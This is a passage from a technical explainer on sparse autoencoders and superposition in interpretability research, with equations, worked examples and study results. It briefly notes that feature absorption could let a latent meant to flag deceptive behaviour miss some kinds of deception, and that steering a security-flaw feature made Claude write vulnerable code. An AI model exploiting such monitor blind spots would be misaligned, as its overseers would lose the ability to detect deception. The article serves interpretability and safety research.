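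Anthropic's work on superposition shifted the emphasis. *Toy Models of Superposition* offered a reason why neurons would be mixed, and some hope that a cleaner set of units underlay them. By May 2023 superposition was the focus of Olah's group. Anthropic then showed that sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of candidate features (called latents) from a layer's activations, could recover meaningful units from a one-layer language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recall in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major concern at that point was whether the method would scale to state-of-the-art models, so the old worry about scale had become partly a worry about finding units at scale.

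*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by many researchers from several companies and universities, explains why the obvious parts of a network make poor units. Attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, can be polysemantic too. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may span several of them. The review puts decomposition first because the work starts there, not because it ranks decomposition as the hardest step.

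*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) states the claim most plainly: "The deepest obstacle for mechanistic interpretability is the structure of learned representations." Sawant and Krejčí argue that superposition makes explanations of single neurons fragile, and that probes and saliency maps can mislead when researchers apply them directly to raw activations. But they also say the field's "central open question" is whether its techniques can scale to frontier models. Their paper is a scoping review, which maps a literature without grading the quality of the studies, so it is better evidence of what the field believes than of whether the belief is true.

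### A test with human participants

The argument depends partly on whether people can make more sense of other units than of neurons, which can be tested directly. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested this on image networks, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) published a revised version as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

They took 80 neurons from each of two widely used image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For comparison, they learned directions that combine neurons, using non-negative matrix factorisation as Olah's group had in 2018. Unlike Olah's group, they factorised the activations of many images together, so each direction has the same definition across images.

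In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting photographs and two new ones, and had to pick the new one that matched the activating set. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. However, if the contrasting photographs show monkeys, for example, a participant can rule out a new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the unit detects. The second experiment therefore drew the contrasting photographs from classes similar to those of the activating ones. In total, 481 people gave 16,835 answers.

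| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Contrast from similar classes | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Second network | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The advantage of the learned directions over neurons grew in deeper layers. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, then in the second experiment they recognised it in about 70 per cent of trials with learned directions and 52 per cent with neurons. The patterns for neurons were therefore harder to recognise but still often recognisable, roughly as one would expect of a partially distributed code.

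Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each learned direction spreads over the neurons. Directions spread more widely in ResNet50 than in VGG16, and ResNet50 was the more interpretable network only when people judged directions instead of neurons. Colin and colleagues interpret the wider spread as greater superposition, although a merely rotated code would look similar on this measure.

As the paper acknowledges, the test measures only whether a set of pictures looks coherent, and people can group pictures correctly without understanding what unites them. The 2024 version also reported that blocking the learned directions lowered ResNet50's class scores more than blocking the neurons did, except in the earliest group of layers, and concluded that the network relied more on the directions. The 2026 version estimates importance from activations and gradients instead, and finds no significant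 difference for ResNet50. So the study supports the claim that better units are easier to describe, but it no longer gives much reason to think the classifier depends on them more.

### Other candidates for the main obstacle

Unreliable attribution could be just as serious an obstacle. Even with perfect units, it may be unclear how to divide credit among them, as when a labrador score requires both an ear and a snout. Redundancy makes this worse. Sawant and Krejčí describe work on induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. When researchers removed the strongest one, weaker heads took over with almost no loss of accuracy, so it would get almost no credit in a removal test. Attribution can also depend on the comparison chosen. In a task about comparing years, the circuit that researchers found could change substantially depending on whether their contrasting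 prompt used a year ending in 00 or 01.

Better units wouldn't solve all of these problems, but the two-neuron example suggests why many researchers want to fix the units first. They learn very little from exact attribution to bad units, but even rough attribution to good units gives them a claim they can test, such as "the ear raised the score".

The number of units is a stronger candidate, and Olah named scale as the main obstacle in 2021. Sawant and Krejčí report that the largest models may need dictionaries of tens to hundreds of millions of features. At one minute each, a person would need about 190 years to read a hundred million descriptions, before studying any interactions between features. Machines could do much of the reading, and structure in the network can reduce the work. Olah notes that symmetries, such as the same detector recurring at different angles, simplify some early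 vision circuits by as much as a factor of fifty.

The number of features also depends on what we count as one feature. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and in the limit it could learn one for every example in its training data. In practice, a latent for "math" may split into "algebra" and "geometry" as the dictionary grows, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that such splitting is not robust. The problem of having too many features therefore comes partly from the choice of unit, but a large model may also have more real features than anyone can use.

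The lack of ground truth is harder to separate from the problem of identifying distributed representations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders of one common type with random baselines, and the baselines stayed competitive on four key measures. If researchers can't distinguish good units from partly random ones, they can't tell whether a new method is an improvement. This is arguably the same obstacle, since identifying a feature includes showing that the network uses it. If so, the difficulty lies as much in testing decompositions as in inventing them.

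### The strong feature hypothesis

Everything so far assumes that a network has a definite set of features to find. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind when he wrote his essay, doubts this. He distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions in activation space, from a strong one, that they represent everything they compute with this way. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Together, the strong hypothesis and this assumption imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.

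Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported, but many examples of meaningful directions don't show that a network contains nothing else. He argues that some research plans need the strong hypothesis. One such plan is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. He finds this strategy in both *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*.

He also questions whether every unit represents something in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a precise function but corresponds to nothing in either. If a network had such a counter, collecting the texts that activate it would reveal little. Smith found a milder version of this problem in small Pythia models. Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, but the texts that activated them most suggested a more specific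 role.

His deeper objection, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a network may know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program could know how a knight moves by looking up a stored rule, but then something has to apply the rule, and if that also requires looking up a rule, the explanation never ends. At some point the program must behave correctly without looking up a rule. A collection of circuits could therefore produce only legal knight moves without any "knight rule" for a dictionary to capture. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. On this view, circuits may be more basic than features, which they produce only sometimes.

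In reply to the first point, a complete pipeline needs units that researchers can consider separately, but these don't all have to stand for familiar concepts. A counter would qualify, provided that researchers looked at what it causes as well as what activates it. The regress argument also leaves room for features, because a feature can be the result of one tacit step and the input to the next. It does count against treating a catalogue of features as a full explanation, because the steps between them still need explaining.

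The strong hypothesis is hard to test by experiment. One commenter on the essay pointed out that, with current methods, researchers can't tell whether the hypothesis is false or whether it is true but involves features people can't interpret. Smith replied that one kind of evidence against it would be a structure that has a clear function but that nobody can usefully break down into single directions.

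In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been a better title. He thought the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that give every feature a single meaning, and he saw the field moving away from them. He considered the hypothesis more defensible if it leaves open what the directions mean, though he remained sceptical of that version too. He still regards sparse autoencoders as useful approximations for exploring and debugging a model, but doesn't expect them to reveal its true variables.

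## How do sparse autoencoders search for the features?

The pentagon was easy to read because we already knew its five directions. In a trained network, a sparse autoencoder has to estimate both the directions and how strongly each one is present on each input.

### Why the usual methods run out of directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find important directions in data. It picks the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. In a layer with 512 dimensions, PCA can find at most 512 such directions. If the layer stores 2,000 features, at least 1,488 of them won't get their own direction. Shi and colleagues point out that factor analysis and ordinary independent component analysis have the same limit.

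On the pentagon, PCA doesn't even find two of the five directions. If the features are independent and equally common, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, so no pair of axes is better than any other.

An overcomplete dictionary contains more directions than the layer has dimensions. This removes the limit but makes the answer ambiguous, because any activation has infinitely many exact descriptions. In the pentagon, for instance, directions 1 and 3, each at strength 1, add up to direction 2 at strength 0.618. Researchers prefer the sparser description, with few active directions and a small total strength, on the assumption that features seldom occur together. In this example, the sparser description is direction 2 alone, with a total strength of 0.618 instead of 2.

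The same preference also helps to find the directions themselves. When only one feature is on at a time, the pentagon's activations lie along five rays from the centre. Suppose a dictionary instead has the four directions right (along ray 1), up, left and down. Rebuilding a point at distance 1 along ray 2 then takes 0.309 of "right" and 0.951 of "up", a total of 1.26. If the dictionary has a direction along ray 2, the total is only 1. Over many activations, the total is smallest when the dictionary's directions follow the rays.

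Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) traces it to work by Olshausen and Field in 1997. Researchers later applied it to word embeddings. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 experiment in which Faruqui and colleagues asked people to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. People were right 57 per cent of the time for groups drawn from the raw embeddings and 71 per cent for groups drawn from sparse codes.

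Finding the sparsest description exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classic approximations before settling on the autoencoder, which is simpler and weaker. They chose it because it can handle billions of examples, and because they worried that a slow, powerful solver might recover features that the network itself can't access, since the next layer has only weighted sums and a ReLU to work with. This second argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers repeated it without testing it. An autoencoder may also miss features that a better solver could recover.

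### The equations

Let $h$ be the layer's activations on one input, a list of $d$ numbers. The researcher chooses how many latents to use, $M$, usually far more than $d$. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,M.$$

Here $u_i$ is the list of weights that latent $i$ applies to the layer, $b_i$ is its bias and $z_i$ is its activation. The decoder then tries to rebuild the layer:

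$$\hat h=c+\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes and $c$ is a fixed offset. The directions $v_i$ are the candidates for the network's feature directions. The encoder weights $u_i$ can point elsewhere, because the best direction for detecting a feature among overlapping ones may differ from the direction that stores it.

Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over many activations. Templeton and colleagues used

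$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\lVert v_i\rVert.$$

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second part, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty must include the length $\lVert v_i\rVert$ because otherwise training could halve every $z_i$ and double every $v_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations.

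Training uses the total strength of the latents as a smooth substitute for the number of active latents. The number would measure sparsity more directly, but a small change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training.

To train the autoencoder, researchers run the network on a large body of text and record the layer's activations. They then adjust $u$, $b$, $v$ and $c$ by gradient descent, leaving the network's own weights fixed. They supply no labels, and this version of the loss does not depend on what the activations do later in the network. Since a latent's effect on the output played no part in its training, Bricken and colleagues used that effect to check their interpretation of the latent.

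### One activation, four rules

Take a dictionary whose five directions are those of the pentagon, 72 degrees apart, with the encoder weights equal to the directions and no offset. The input contains only feature 1, at strength 0.8. Before any bias, the five encoder readings are

$$0.8,\quad 0.247,\quad -0.647,\quad -0.647,\quad 0.247.$$

A bias of −0.309 turns the first reading into 0.491 and makes the others negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The autoencoder identifies the right feature but rebuilds it at 0.491 instead of 0.8, an underestimate called shrinkage.

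Rescaling doesn't fix this, because the bias subtracts the same amount from strong and weak features. Multiplying by 1.447 corrected a feature of strength 1 earlier, but here it gives only 0.71.

The penalty also causes shrinkage directly. If one latent with a direction of length 1 reconstructs a feature of strength $s$, its loss is $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=s-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.618$ and $s=0.8$, the best value of $z$ is 0.491, so training with that penalty would not remove the error.

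Other rules for deciding which latents are active give different results on the same input:

| Rule | Activations of latents 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| ReLU with bias −0.309 | 0.491, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.309 and no bias | 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, keeping one | 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, keeping two | 0.8, 0.247, 0, 0, 0 (or 0.247 on latent 5) |

JumpReLU sets a reading to zero if it is below the threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest readings. Both can return the full 0.8, but if TopK is set to keep two readings, it also keeps one for a feature that isn't there.

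### What the variants repair

Much of the work on autoencoders since 2023 has addressed faults like these. The Gated SAE deals with shrinkage by calculating whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and applying the penalty only to the first calculation. According to Shi and colleagues, it needed about half as many active latents for the same accuracy at many of the places tested. Most of the gain came from better directions, and only a small part from removing shrinkage. In a blinded test, however, people found its latents about as interpretable as those of the ordinary version.

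JumpReLU combines the two decisions in one rule, with a separate learned threshold for each latent. It also penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total strength, so a strong activation is penalized no more than a weak one. Because the count has no useful gradient, training approximates the jump at each threshold with a slope over a narrow band.

An L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, so researchers may have to try several values of $\lambda$ to get the number of active latents they want. TopK lets them set that number directly. But inputs contain different numbers of features, so a fixed number is too high for some and too low for others. BatchTopK therefore applies the limit to a whole batch. With a batch of 4,096 activations and an average of 50 active latents, it keeps the 204,800 largest readings in the batch, so an input with many features can use 90 latents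 and one with few can use 10.

Latents can also die. If a latent's reading is negative on every input, its activation and the gradient for its weights are always zero, so training never changes it again. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of such latents to match inputs that the autoencoder rebuilt badly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the paper that scaled up TopK, instead added a loss that trains dead latents to rebuild whatever the live ones fail to. Shi and colleagues report that without such measures up to 90 per cent of latents died in large dictionaries. The paper's own ReLU autoencoders had few dead latents too, though, so the problem depends heavily on the details of training.

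Sparsity can also favor the wrong units. Suppose a layer stores "red" and "square" along two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. For a red square, two separate latents give an L1 penalty of 2. A single "red square" latent pointing between them gives a penalty of only 1.41 and halves the number of active latents. If red squares are common, merging the features lowers the sparsity penalty, even when the network stores them separately.

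Matryoshka SAEs counteract this by training several nested dictionaries. For example, the first thousand latents might have to rebuild the activations by themselves, then the first four thousand, then all of them. Because the early latents have to rebuild the activations without the later ones, they tend to stay general. On Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, this cut the rate of absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role, from 0.49 to 0.05 in a test on the first letters of words. However, the autoencoder explained two percentage points less of the variance. In board-game networks whose true features were known, the Matryoshka version did no better than the others. The nesting also builds in the researchers' assumption that features run from general to specific, and it will help only where they do.

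### Training on the network's output

All these variants still train the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations, and squared error gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. Suppose direction A has a variance of 100 and no effect on the output, while direction B has a variance of 1 and determines the output. Losing 2 per cent of the variance along A adds 2 to the error, while losing B completely adds only 1. An autoencoder with few spare latents will therefore use them for A.

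In 2024, Braun and colleagues instead trained autoencoders to preserve the network's output. Their method replaces the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, runs the rest of the network, and compares the resulting next-word probabilities with the original ones. The loss is the KL divergence between the two, which is zero only when they are identical. One version also trains the autoencoder to preserve the activations of later layers.

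Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary autoencoder with 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction. The version trained on the output and later layers had two latents there. When the researchers replaced the activations along that direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first word or word fragment of the text, the output barely changed. So an ordinary autoencoder can devote hundreds of latents to something the network hardly uses.

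With the same number of active latents, an autoencoder trained on the network's output also damaged the network's predictions less than 45 per cent as much as an ordinary autoencoder did. But autoencoders trained only on the output learned different latents from different random starts, and could lead the later layers to compute the right output differently than they normally would. Matching the output isn't enough to explain how the network works, which is presumably why the version that also reconstructs later layers is more useful for a complete pipeline.

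It is hard to say which variant is best. Gated and output-trained autoencoders each needed about half as many active latents as an ordinary one, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody had compared the two under matched conditions or combined them. Whether Gated or TopK autoencoders rank higher depends on how the test is set up.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

Bricken and colleagues started with about the simplest language model that has ordinary neurons, a one-layer model with 512 of them. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

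One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is most strongly active. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The latent's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. A dictionary trained on a second model, which differed only in its random start, contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original latent.

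This is good evidence that an autoencoder can recover something that is spread over many neurons and affects the output. Bricken and colleagues say they picked such examples because they were easy to analyse, so the examples don't show what the typical latent is like.

Later dictionaries were much larger:

| Network | Year | Where | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 2023 | Its 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 latents |
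| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | Middle of the network | About 1, 4 and 34 million latents |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | Activations from one place | 16 million latents, 7 per cent of them dead |
| Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) | 2024 | Every layer of two models, some layers of a third | More than 400 autoencoders |
| Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) | 2025 | Every layer of five models | About 16,000 to 1 million latents each |

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Latents that stayed inactive over 10 million tokens were counted as dead. These made up 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest autoencoder, 35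 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

Some of these latents were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to security flaws in code. When the researchers held it at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote code with one such flaw, a buffer overflow.

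The researchers also applied the simple attribution formula of 2018 to latents instead of neurons. They gave Claude the words *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and looked for the latents that made "sad" a more likely next word than "happy". The two latents with the largest effect responded to people wanting to be alone and to expressions of sadness. On their examples, attribution had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of switching latents off.

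McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prioritised coverage over record size in *Gemma Scope 2*, which provides JumpReLU autoencoders at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Dictionaries with a million latents exist only for the residual stream at four depths in each model. The training penalises departures from a target number of active latents, with an additional penalty for latents that fire too often. An aggressive version of this additional penalty removed every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. The team also briefly trained a few of the autoencoders further on the network's output.

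McDougall and colleagues say they are now less excited about basic research into new autoencoder designs than about using existing ones for practical problems. They also say the field has no agreed measure of how good an autoencoder is.

### What the Claude study was missing

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. For example, Claude could list every London borough when asked, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods.

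They also had worries that a larger dictionary wouldn't address. Their loss was only a proxy for what they cared about, since nobody knows how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a sparser result. They believed shrinkage did significant harm, and their attempt to fix it improved the measurements but made the latents less interpretable. Many features might also be spread across layers or attention heads, where this kind of autoencoder can't separate them.

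### What the number of latents means

The researcher chooses $M$ before training, mostly according to the available computing power, so the sizes in the table don't estimate how many features a network has. For Claude, Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents grew steadily with computing power. With ten times as much, they would have trained a larger dictionary on the same model. Counting only the live latents doesn't give the number of features either, because several latents can overlap or share one feature. The first Gemma Scope team warned that 30 million latents would not establish that there were 30 million features.

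A larger dictionary can give rarer concepts their own latents. In the Claude dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for the same chance. The training data might have to grow in proportion, if a concept must appear a certain number of times for a latent to learn it.

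A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the rebuilt activations. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. So the autoencoder may have represented the boroughs without their own latents as combinations of other latents, rather than lost the information about them. Claude may also represent them as combinations.

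Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, compare dictionary size to the resolution of a measurement, since larger dictionaries often split latents into finer ones. They argue that the resolution should match the finest distinctions the network has learned. They propose using tools from statistical physics to look for that scale, but for now researchers have to choose a dictionary size without knowing the right scale.

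## Are the recovered units the network's own features?

A latent can help reconstruct the activations, and even have a clear meaning, without matching any of the network's own features. Identification means showing that the latent matches one.

### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues separate six claims that researchers make about features, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The table applies each claim to a floppy-ear feature.

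| Claim | What the researcher asserts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The layer carries some information about floppy ears | Some decoder predicts them better than a guess that ignores the layer |
| Accessibility | A certain kind of decoder can read the feature | That kind of decoder, such as a linear one, recovers its value to within a stated error |
| Identification | The recovered direction is the network's own direction for floppy ears | A match with the true direction, or assumptions that allow only one answer |
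| Substitutability | The rebuilt activations can replace the real ones | The network behaves the same after the replacement |
| Causal use | The network uses the feature | Changing the feature changes the behaviour by the claimed route |
| Mechanistic explanation | The account describes how the network computes with the feature | Correct predictions about interventions that played no part in building the account |

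The claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. Autoencoders trained only on the network's output do well on substitutability, but they learn different latents from different random starts, and these can't all be the network's own. Causal use doesn't require identification either. For example, turning up a latent whose direction mixes "floppy ear" with "brown fur" may still raise the labrador score.

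A complete pipeline must identify the network's true features, but the existing proofs that this is possible rely on assumptions about those features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 proof that one kind of autoencoder recovers the true features if the activations follow a certain statistical model. In another 2025 analysis, even the best possible solutions recover them only under strict sparsity conditions. Such assumptions are hard to check in a trained network because they concern the features that researchers are trying to find.

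### Absorption

An autoencoder can rebuild every activation perfectly and still return the wrong units. The simplest known case involves a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. For example, a feature for the word "short" is a child of a feature for words that start with S.

Let the parent have direction $w_1$ and the child direction $w_2$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is on. Both features are on 20 per cent of the time, the parent alone is on 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise the activation $h$ is zero. Shi and colleagues, building on a proof by Chanin and colleagues, consider dictionaries with two latents and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

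$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1-\delta w_2)\cdot h\big),\quad v_1=w_1,$$

$$z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\cdot h),\quad v_2=w_2+\delta w_1.$$

If $\delta=0$, each latent matches one feature. As $\delta$ grows, the parent's latent fires less when the child is present, and the child's latent makes up the difference. With both features on, the rebuilt activation is

$$(1-\delta)w_1+(w_2+\delta w_1)=w_1+w_2,$$

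which is exactly right for any $\delta$. With the parent alone on, only the first latent fires, and the result is again exact. Reconstruction error therefore can't distinguish between these dictionaries, but the sparsity penalty can.

| Features on | Share of inputs | Latents 1 and 2 at $\delta=0$ | Latents 1 and 2 at $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent alone | 30% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
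| Parent and child | 20% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average penalty | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The penalty falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss. In that dictionary, the parent latent does not activate on 40 per cent of the inputs that contain the parent feature. This is called absorption, where a specific latent represents the general feature on some inputs in place of the general latent.

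The average number of active latents also falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so penalising that number instead of the total strength wouldn't remove the incentive. If the penalty includes the lengths of the directions, as it did for Templeton and colleagues, it still falls, but only to 0.58.

Comparing directions may not reveal the problem, because the parent latent's direction $v_1$ is exactly right and the fault is in the encoder. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Bal on synthetic data in which 22 features had latents with closely matching directions (cosines above 0.90). In a well-trained autoencoder, two of those latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded one.

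The construction shows that the loss can favour absorption, but not that training will always produce it. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained small autoencoders on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When a child feature could occur only together with its parent, the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, as in the table. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated features correctly.

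### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues studied a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, using spelling, where the right answers are easy to check. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few solved examples. They trained a linear probe to read the first letter from the activations, then looked for latents that did the same.

In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision (how often the latent is right when it fires) with recall (what share of the S words it catches). But it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

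The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". To see whether this mattered to the model, the researchers set latent 1085 to zero and measured how far the logit for S exceeded the average logit of the other letters. According to Shi and colleagues, that lead fell by more than 6, while setting any other latent to zero changed it by less than 0.5. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

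This is strong causal evidence, but it covers only one latent in one dictionary. To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that all the main latents for that letter missed. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, whose direction aligned at least slightly with the probe's, affected the spelling much more than the rest did. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also found absorption in autoencoders they had trained on two other small language models.

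The exact rates matter less than the fact that absorption keeps appearing. They depend on thresholds the researchers chose by inspecting the data, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how many of the counted cases are false positives. Chanin and colleagues think their count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires only weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, avoids this limit by measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, without switching latents off. In its comparison of more than 200 dictionaries, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka.

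Absorption is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. A latent for deceptive behaviour might look right on every example that activates it and still miss a kind of deception that has its own latent, and looking at its strongest activations would never reveal the gap.

### Splitting and merging

Wider dictionaries also split features. In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". That kind of splitting does little harm, because a researcher can see what both latents do and combine them.

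A split is harder to interpret when nothing in the data corresponds to it. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made artificial data with only two true features. Each data point came from one of two round clouds in 100 dimensions, with equal probability. At every sparsity weight they tried up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two latents. This is probably because 1,000 directions can reconstruct some of the random scatter within each cloud, while two can't.

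More training data wouldn't help, because the comparison already assumes an unlimited amount. So finding finer latents with a larger dictionary doesn't by itself show that the network has finer features. The same researchers found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. Which of two names came first in a sentence is a property with only two values, but it was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning, and the sets mostly didn't overlap.

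Dictionaries that are too narrow have the opposite problem and merge features. Suppose the autoencoder has a single latent for the parent and child above, with no offset and no sparsity penalty. If the latent points along the parent's direction, it misses the child whenever the child is active, and the average squared error is 0.2. Tilting it to two parts parent and one part child cuts the error to 0.1. Minimizing reconstruction error is therefore enough to produce a latent that matches neither feature. Researchers call this "hedging", and it gets stronger as the dictionary gets narrower.

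Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that autoencoders mix correlated features when too few latents are active, and mix features in other ways when too many are. The study concluded that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few active latents.

However, a split or merged latent isn't necessarily a mistake. The network may store two correlated features along one direction, in which case the merged latent describes the network correctly. The dictionary alone isn't enough to show that a latent is wrong, because that requires evidence about what the network does.

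### Synthetic data with known directions

Researchers can test an autoencoder by generating activations from features they have chosen and checking whether it finds them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as its features. Each was active 0.625 per cent of the time, so an average of twenty were active at once. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of twenty active at once, matching the number of features and the average number active. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

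Three of the four designs tested explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered only three, while the fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. The paper's explanation is that TopK limits active latents more strictly, which leaves fewer other ways to rebuild the activations.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in practice. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions, especially for rare features.

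The test is harsh, though. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so twenty active features add interference of about 0.45 to the reading of an inactive one. This pushes the readings of roughly forty inactive features above 1, the typical strength of an active feature. An encoder that reads each feature along its own direction would therefore select many wrong latents even with the true dictionary. Real layers may be less crowded. If 80 features were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same estimate would give interference of about 0.19, but the number of features active in a real layer is unknown.

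Independent random features also lack the parent-child relationships that cause absorption. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated more realistic data, whose features form hierarchies, correlate with one another and occur at very unequal frequencies. They used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and recommended dictionaries of 4,096 latents, because they assumed that real networks also have more features than a dictionary can hold. Good reconstruction again did not guarantee good latents. Matching pursuit, a design with a more powerful encoder, used the interference between features to improve its reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

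*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on this data. When each latent was paired with a different true feature, the average cosine between them ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across autoencoders. Yet in one standard test, probes that used a single latent to detect a known feature were nearly always more than 99 per cent accurate. An accurate probe therefore shows that a feature is accessible from a latent, but not that the autoencoder has identified the feature's direction.

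### Chess and Othello

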